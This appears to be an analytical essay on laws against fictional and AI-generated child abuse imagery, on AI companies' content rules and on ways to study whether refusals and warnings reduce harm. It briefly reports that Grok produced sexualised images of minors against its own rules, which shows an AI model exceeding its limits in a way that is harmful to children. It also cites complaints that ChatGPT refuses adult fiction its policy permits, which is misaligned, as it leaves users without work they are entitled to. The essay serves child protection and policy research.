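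The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also makes it a crime to make, adapt, possess or supply a tool designed to create child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, the offence covers tools for making prohibited drawings as well as realistic images, but in Scotland it covers only tools for making realistic images. The Act also extends an existing ban on possessing guides to child abuse to include guides to making such images.

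The Act became law on 29 April 2026, but only some of it took effect on 29 June, according to the law firm DWF (2026). The official text of 25 August still lists the offences on image-making tools and guides as not in force. In October the Home Office (2026) published police guidance on separate offences covering tools that produce fake intimate images.

From 6 November 2026, the Act also criminalises pornography in England and Wales that shows strangulation, incest or adults pretending to be under 16, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Government To Ban Porn Showing Choking and Depicting Incest Starting November* (2026). It therefore bans some depictions of harmful acts even when every performer is a consenting adult.

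A 2011 European Union directive allowed member states to exempt realistic images that someone made without using real abuse images and kept for private use. Negotiators agreed on a revision in June 2026, as the European Parliament (2026) announced in *Combating child sexual abuse*. The revised definition of abuse material covers AI-generated content even if made for personal use, according to ECPAT's *A Win for Children, With More Work Ahead*. The revision would also criminalise designing, adapting or distributing AI systems to produce such material. The deal was provisional when The Brussels Times reported it, and still needed formal approval from the Parliament and the Council. Member states must then write a new directive into national law before anyone can be prosecuted under it.

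Japanese law distinguishes mainly between real and invented children. When parliament made possession of child pornography a crime in 2014, it left out manga, animation and computer graphics that depict invented children. In 2020 the Supreme Court upheld a conviction for computer graphics modelled on photographs of a real girl. Selling obscene drawings can still break Japan's general obscenity law, whatever the age of the characters, but merely owning them does not.

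The main American, British and Japanese laws described here apply to images, so text-only role-play with a chatbot usually falls outside them. General obscenity laws can still apply to text, particularly if someone distributes it. The boundary between text and images is also becoming less clear in practice. In 2025 the IWF found companion sites where users could have sexual conversations with characters simulating children and generate criminal images alongside the chat.

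### What each law rests on

A law against this material can rest on harm to a depicted child, on a prediction about what users will do, or on the view that the material is wrong in itself. Legislators often mix these reasons, so the last column of the table is partly a matter of judgement.

| Law | Status | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| US ban on images of real children | In force | Harm to the depicted child |
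| US ban on virtual images (1996) | Struck down in 2002 | Predicted behaviour |
| US ban on obscene images of real or invented minors (2003) | In force, but not for home possession of images of invented minors in three states | Morality, with predicted behaviour as a further argument |
| UK ban on drawings (2009) | In force | Morality and predicted behaviour |
| UK offence on image-making tools | Passed in April 2026, not in force on 25 August | Harm to depicted children and predicted behaviour |
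| Pornography offences in England and Wales | From 6 November 2026 | Morality and predicted behaviour |
| Revised EU directive | Provisional agreement in June 2026 | Harm to depicted children and predicted behaviour |
| Japanese ban on possession (2014) | Enacted | Harm to the depicted child |

Evidence about outlets matters more to some of these laws than to others. A good study showing that fictional images reduced abuse would greatly weaken the argument that drawings should be banned because of what users might do next. It would not weaken the case against altering a photograph of a real child, or give people who think sexual depictions of children are wrong in themselves a reason to change their minds. A study showing that fiction increased abuse could matter a great deal in the United States, where the Supreme Court has asked for a stronger connection between such material and abuse.

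### The dispute over civil liberties

The civil-liberties objection is that a ban on privately owned fiction punishes people for their thoughts or for crimes they have not committed. If an image depicts no real person and its owner never shows it to anyone, it could harm others only through its training data or his later behaviour. Most users would probably never abuse a child. If users of fiction committed recorded contact offences at the same five-year rate as men known only for CSAM offences (0.6%), a ban based only on that risk would cover about 166 people with no recorded contact offence in that period for every one who had one.

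That alone doesn't make a ban unreasonable. Drink-driving laws also punish many people who would have got home without hurting anyone. But researchers have measured how much alcohol raises the risk of a crash, and nobody has established whether fictional material raises the risk of abuse.

Jeremy Malcolm, a digital rights lawyer, argued in 2025 that enforcing laws against fictional material diverts effort from cases with real victims. His argument is most persuasive for drawings, which no investigator would mistake for a recording of a child in danger. It is weaker for realistic images, because police have to examine them whether or not they are legal. Drawings and other non-photographic images made up about 1% of the AI-generated items that the IWF judged illegal in 2025 (82 of 8,111). This suggests they took up little of the IWF's effort on AI material, but the figures don't show how police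 divide their time.

Child-protection groups reply that much of the supposedly fictional material has real victims. The IWF argues that altered images harm survivors again, that no evidence shows AI-generated CSAM is an effective way to reduce harm, and that offenders exploit differences between national laws. Responding to the EU agreement, the IWF (2026) says the revised directive closes critical gaps of this kind.

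The point about survivors is strong and holds however the material affects its users. The IWF's claim that the material also leads viewers towards abuse has less support. *Harm without limits* cites a 2021 survey by Protect Children in which 37% of 5,171 respondents said they had sought contact with a child after viewing CSAM. The survey had no comparison group and did not report separately on people who used only synthetic images.

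These replies justify banning altered pictures of real children and models trained on abuse images. They don't apply to a written story or a hand-drawn picture of an invented child, so a ban on those needs evidence about behaviour or an openly moral argument. Realistic images of invented children fall in between. A law could ban them for the reason Thomas suggested, that they make it harder to enforce the law against real abuse images, without banning stories or obvious drawings.

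## What should AI companies allow, refuse and measure?

Most laws on abuse material apply to images, so AI companies usually decide for themselves what a chatbot may write. The leading companies all forbid sexual content about children, but they disagree about rape in adult fiction and about gore. Harm to real victims and the law are enough to rule out sexual images of children, but companies are setting rules for text about invented people without knowing how those rules affect offending.

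### The companies' published rules

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November 2026. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers its chatbot Claude, and Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* list what Gemini should avoid producing. The rules of SpaceXSI (2026), formerly xAI, cover the chatbot Grok. Common Sense Media (2026), an American group that reviews media for families, says Grok's companion characters engage in uncensored erotic role-play.

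| Request | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | SpaceXSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content involving minors | Bans it | Bans it, "including in fictional settings" | Bans it | Bans it |
| Adult fiction about non-consensual sex | Bans "sexual violence" without mentioning fiction | Bans all sexually explicit content | Bans depictions of rape, but considers context | No specific rule |
| Graphic violence in fiction | No specific rule | Bans promoting, trivialising or glorifying it | Bans gratuitous violence, "whether real or fictional" | No specific rule |
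| Fantasies of harming a named real person | Bans threats and harassment | Bans promoting violence against individuals or celebrating their suffering | Bans calls to attack or kill individuals | Bans sexual images of real people and promoting serious harm to human life |

Anthropic's ban on sexualising minors explicitly covers stories and role-play, and OpenAI applies its own ban in the same way. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) describes how the company blocks attempts to get sexual stories about minors and closes the accounts involved.

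The rules are least clear about private violent fantasies involving real people, which none of the four companies mentions. If a man asks for a story in which he tortures his former partner, and never sends it to her, it isn't clear that he has threatened or harassed anyone. Anthropic's ban on celebrating an individual's suffering probably still covers his request.

OpenAI loosened its rules on adult fiction in February 2025, when it changed its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. Wilkins's *OpenAI Says It Will Move to Allow Smut* quotes the new rule that "only sexual content involving minors is considered prohibited". Erotica and gore counted as "sensitive" content, which the models could produce in appropriate contexts, according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* by the blogger thezvi. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an erotic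 "adult mode" for ChatGPT. The company delayed it twice and then shelved it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that in September 2026 the mode still had no launch date and ChatGPT still restricted erotic requests.

### The reasons they give

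OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) aims to maximise users' autonomy as far as is "safe and feasible". *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates hard rules, which no user or developer can override, from defaults, which they can. The hard rules mostly concern catastrophic risks, direct physical harm and breaking the law. OpenAI argues that if it trained its models to decide which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

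Google wants Gemini to avoid "real-world harm or offence", so it can refuse offensive content without evidence that the content leads to crime. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans content made for "pornography or sexual gratification" but allows exceptions for artistic, educational and similar work. The policy could therefore allow a rape scene in a serious novel but forbid it when someone wants it for arousal. Since sexual outlets are meant for arousal, this rules them out almost by definition.

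Anthropic describes its policy as a balance between beneficial uses and potential harms, but gives no separate reason for banning erotica about adults. According to Anthropic's *Child safety guidance for developers*, its own consumer apps are for adults only and Claude doesn't make photorealistic images, so protecting children and preventing fake photographs cannot fully explain the ban. SpaceXSI says it wants to give users as much control as possible, as long as they obey the law and don't harm people.

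The companies don't claim in any of the four sets of rules that fiction makes its readers more likely to offend. That is to their credit, since no study has shown it. It also means that a user can't tell whether a company refuses a request because it thinks the content is dangerous, thinks it is immoral or wants to protect its reputation.

A written rule does not guarantee that a system will follow it. Bloomberg's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026) reported that Grok created and published images of minors in minimal clothing in early January 2026, apparently breaking its own rules. Two weeks later, xAI stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). Common Sense Media found that Grok's companions could drift into explicit content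 even with teenage accounts. The app also sent notifications inviting users to continue sexual scenes and rewarded regular use with special clothing for the characters. Features like these can draw in people who were not looking for an outlet.

### How many new users are too many?

The net harm of an outlet is the change in offending among people already inclined to offend, plus the change among new users, plus any harm caused by producing it. A company doesn't know any of these amounts, but it can work out which of them would determine whether the outlet causes net harm.

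Suppose, as in the earlier example, that an outlet prevents 50 offences a year among 10,000 inclined users. The table shows the net change in offences for different numbers of new users and different effects on them. All the numbers are invented, and the example assumes that production harms nobody.

| New users for each inclined user | Each new user's yearly risk rises by 0.06 points | By 0.006 points | By 0.0006 points |
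|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44 fewer | 49 fewer | 50 fewer |
| 10 | 10 more | 44 fewer | 49 fewer |
| 100 | 550 more | 10 more | 44 fewer |

Doubling the size of the whole service doubles every figure in the table, but whether the outlet does net harm depends on the ratio of new users to inclined ones. At the largest effect in the table, the outlet does net harm once there are more than about eight new users for each inclined one. At the middle effect, the threshold is about 83 to one. If the outlet makes inclined users more dangerous instead of less, every figure in the table is an increase in harm.

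The ratio is close to zero for a clinic that supplies fiction only to its patients, but it could be very high for a general chatbot, and some of the chatbot's new users would be children. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports that OpenAI's age check mistook minors for adults in about 12% of cases, and that about 100 million minors use its services each week. If that error rate held for all of them, 12 million minors could have used adult mode. If the mode had prevented 500 offences a year by inclined adults, one extra offence a year for every 24,000 of those minors would have cancelled the benefit. Probably far fewer minors would have used it, but the calculation shows why the age check mattered so much.

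### Four kinds of request

AI companies can refuse to generate sexual images of children even if there is evidence that such images calm some users, because the images cause harm in other ways. Sexually altered pictures of real children hurt those children, and models trained on abuse images use recordings of real victims. American companies that know of apparent child sexual abuse material must also report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), whatever its effect on users.

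Sexual text about invented children is a harder case, because producing it need not harm anyone and the main laws on abuse images don't cover it. But a company can't always tell whether the child is invented. OpenAI has seen some users upload CSAM as part of a role-play and others ask its models to describe such images in detail. A user could also base a character on a neighbour's child and change only the name. The text might benefit some users who keep to fiction, but this is unproven, and a company that offered it to the public could not control how many new people used it. Refusal is the better policy for a general chatbot, although it rests on caution rather than on proof that such stories lead to abuse.

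Refusal is harder to justify for fiction about non-consensual sex between invented adults. Studies link violent pornography to sexual aggression only weakly and can't show which causes which. On the role-play site Character.AI, popular violent characters threatened the user more often than the user threatened them, so many people who want such scenes are probably not inclined to rape anyone. The effect on each user is probably close to zero, but the number of users could be very large, so the total effect could still be harmful. I would allow this content as text for adults if the company can keep children out and watches for the signs of escalation described below. A company that prefers not to write erotica can still refuse, but it should not present that preference as crime prevention.

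The evidence is most reassuring for graphic violence without sex. Violent films coincided with fewer assaults, mostly because they kept people occupied, and any harm from the violence itself was small. A ban on fictional gore for adults therefore has to be justified by offence or taste, as Google's partly is.

Requests to imagine hurting a named private person call for more caution than any other text requests about adults. The user has already chosen a victim and may know where to find them. In Bushman's experiment, people who vented while thinking about someone who had criticized them ended up slightly angrier and more aggressive. Such a story would also attract few new users, because hardly anyone else would become curious about hurting that particular person. The verdict therefore depends on how the story affects people who already want to hurt someone, and for a vengeful user it is more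 likely to raise the risk of violence than to lower it. A company should refuse to write the attack but keep talking to the user about his anger and ask whether anyone is in danger. Political satire about a public figure is different, because the writer usually has neither a personal grievance nor access to the target.

### The costs of refusal

A broad ban affects many people who have no harmful desire, such as novelists who write about rape, murder and the abuse of children. In *The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a ChatGPT user complains that the company's models refuse adult fiction that its rules seem to permit. A single post can't show how often this happens, but such refusals do hinder writers whose subject is violence.

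Survivors of child sexual abuse may want to describe what somebody did to them, and people worried about their own attraction to children may want advice. Their messages can contain the same words as a request for abuse material. Suppose 100,000 conversations mention child sexual abuse and 1,000 of them request sexual content. A filter that catches 95% of those requests and wrongly flags 2% of the other conversations will flag 950 correctly and 1,980 wrongly, so about two-thirds of the conversations it flags will be false positives.

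These mistakes matter more if the company closes accounts instead of declining to answer. OpenAI has experts review content that its filters flag, which should catch many errors. Anthropic received 52,000 appeals against account bans in the second half of 2025 and overturned 1,700 of those bans, or about 3%. Those figures cover bans for every reason. They leave out people who never appealed, as well as people whom Claude refused but Anthropic didn't ban, who may be a much larger group.

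People seeking help need companies to treat admitting an attraction to children differently from requesting sexual content. None of the four companies' rules forbids a man from saying that he is attracted to children and afraid of what he might do. A system can refuse to write a sexual story and still tell him where to find confidential treatment. If it ends the conversation as soon as he mentions children, he may not tell anyone else.

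Refusal also sends some users to systems with no rules. Anyone with a suitable computer can run an open-weight model, one whose files the developer has published, and no company will see their requests. Users who switch to such a private model also lose any chance of seeing a warning or a link to a helpline. OpenAI reports that some users it bans create new accounts.

### Does refusal still reduce use?

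When American states restricted pornography sites, most viewing continued through other routes, but about a tenth of the time spent on the most popular sites disappeared. Extra effort, or friction, puts some people off even when they have an alternative. In the Protect Children survey of people searching for CSAM, 33% thought the material had become harder to find and 23% thought it had become easier. These people were still searching despite any difficulty, but the survey could not include anyone who had given up.

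Friction probably deters casually curious people more than determined ones, so it mainly reduces the number of new users. A refusal can therefore reduce offending even if the outlet helps inclined users. In the table's row with ten new users for each inclined one and the largest effect, the outlet prevents 50 offences a year and causes 60. If the company refuses, and 90% of the inclined users but only half of the new ones move to another tool with the same effects, that tool prevents 45 offences and causes 30. The net effect changes from ten more offences a year to 15 fewer.

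If the outlet had no effect on new users, the same refusal would be slightly harmful, because five of the 50 prevented offences would now occur. The numbers are invented, so they can't be used to judge which case is more realistic. But the example shows that "they will only go elsewhere" is an incomplete objection, because the effect of a refusal depends on which users go elsewhere and which give up.

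### Warnings and referral

A company can also pair a refusal with a warning or an offer of help. The best evidence on warnings comes from randomised trials led by the Australian criminologist Jeremy Prichard. In *Effects of Automated Messages on Internet Users Attempting to Access "Barely Legal" Pornography* (2022), his team set up a fake website that claimed to show pornography with performers who looked very young. The 419 men who tried to reach it saw, at random, either no message or one of several warnings. Of those who saw no message, 73% tried to enter, compared with about half of those who read that such material could be illegal. The site contained no pornography, so the trial measured a real choice without giving anybody the material.

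In a second trial by the same group, a fake site offered men free pornography if they uploaded sexual images of women. Warnings again reduced the share who went ahead. Both trials assigned warnings at random, so these differences are good evidence that the warnings worked. But each trial measured only one decision on one site, and some of the men may have found what they wanted elsewhere. Men looking for legal pornography may also be easier to deter than men looking for CSAM.

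The reThink chatbot on Pornhub's UK site warned users who searched for sexual images of children and referred them to a charity's helpline. Most sessions that triggered the warning had no further search for such images. The project's evaluation, by researchers at the University of Tasmania, counted 1,656 requests for more information about the helpline, 490 clicks through to its website and about 68 calls or chats.

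The project's warnings interrupted searches, but only a tiny share of the people who saw one asked for help. Still, once a company has built such a message, showing it again costs almost nothing.

In the Protect Children survey, 34% of respondents remembered seeing a warning while searching for CSAM, and many said it had made them reflect on their behaviour or change it. All of them were searching again when they answered, so the survey missed anyone a warning had stopped for good, and some of the changes respondents described must have been partial or temporary. In a separate December 2025 evidence review, Protect Children calls warnings a promising tool. That seems right for searches, but these trials and surveys did not test warnings inside a chatbot's role-play.

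A chatbot could help more than a fixed message because it can answer questions and respond to shame or fear. But the chatbots that Moore and colleagues studied seldom discouraged users who wrote about hurting others, so a chatbot could also do worse. A company should start with a short, tested message and a link to trained people, and let the model write its own replies only after comparing their results with those of the fixed message.

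### What companies could measure

The Decoder reports that OpenAI shelved adult mode partly to wait for long-term research. AI companies hold much of the data that such research would need, but they mostly publish other information. OpenAI's Model Spec Evals test whether its models follow its rules, and Anthropic publishes counts of bans, appeals and child-safety reports. Neither shows what users do after a refusal. Anthropic reported 5,005 pieces of content in one reporting period, but the total doesn't show how many people were involved, and a rise could be due to better detection.

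OpenAI points out that, by law, American companies may not test their models by trying to produce CSAM, "even simulated". It has supported a New York bill that would give legal protection to companies doing responsible detection work. But a company can study refused requests without producing any of the content, because it only needs to record what users asked for and what they did next.

The simplest study would randomly assign users who ask for forbidden content to receive a plain refusal, a refusal with a legal warning, or a refusal with a link to confidential help. The company would count how many in each group asked again within a month. If 20% did so after a plain refusal, a study with about 900 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 15% in another group. That is less than a tenth of the number needed for the trial of actual offences described at the start,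 and a large company could probably enrol that many people quickly.

A user who repeats a request less often may have lost interest, but he may also have opened a second account, learned to phrase the request differently or moved to a private model. An anonymous survey a few weeks later could help to distinguish these explanations, though people who moved to illegal material would be the least likely to answer. If a request involves CSAM, the company should close the account at once, so it could measure only what happened before the ban and whether the person used the link to get help.

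A helpline can measure how people respond to an AI company's referral messages without telling the company who contacted it. Each version of the message would carry a different link, and the helpline would publish only the number of visits, conversations and people starting treatment for each link. The company could then see whether a message brings people into treatment, which matters more than whether they click.

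A company that decides to allow violent or erotic fiction for adults could study escalation by opening the feature in randomly chosen regions first and in the others six months later. Outside researchers would compare how many accounts in each region later asked for sexual content about children or for violence against a real person. They would need to include every adult account, not only those that used the feature, because people who choose it may already differ from the rest. Such requests should rise in each region after the feature opens there if the fiction leads people on, and fall if it satisfies them.

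This would test what people ask for, not what they do to anyone. Users might also make more extreme requests merely because the new rules made them think anything was allowed, so researchers should check whether a rise lasts. Crime records could supplement the study, but they would probably not show any realistic effect, as with the state laws on pornography sites.

Researchers could send their analysis to the company, which would run it on its own computers and return only totals, so they would not need to read anyone's conversations. The company would leave out small groups so that nobody could recognise a person in the totals. An ethics committee outside the company should approve the plan, and the company should agree beforehand to publish the results whatever they are. Users should know that such studies take place and what the limits of confidentiality are, because a company that finds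 apparent CSAM during the research still has to report it.
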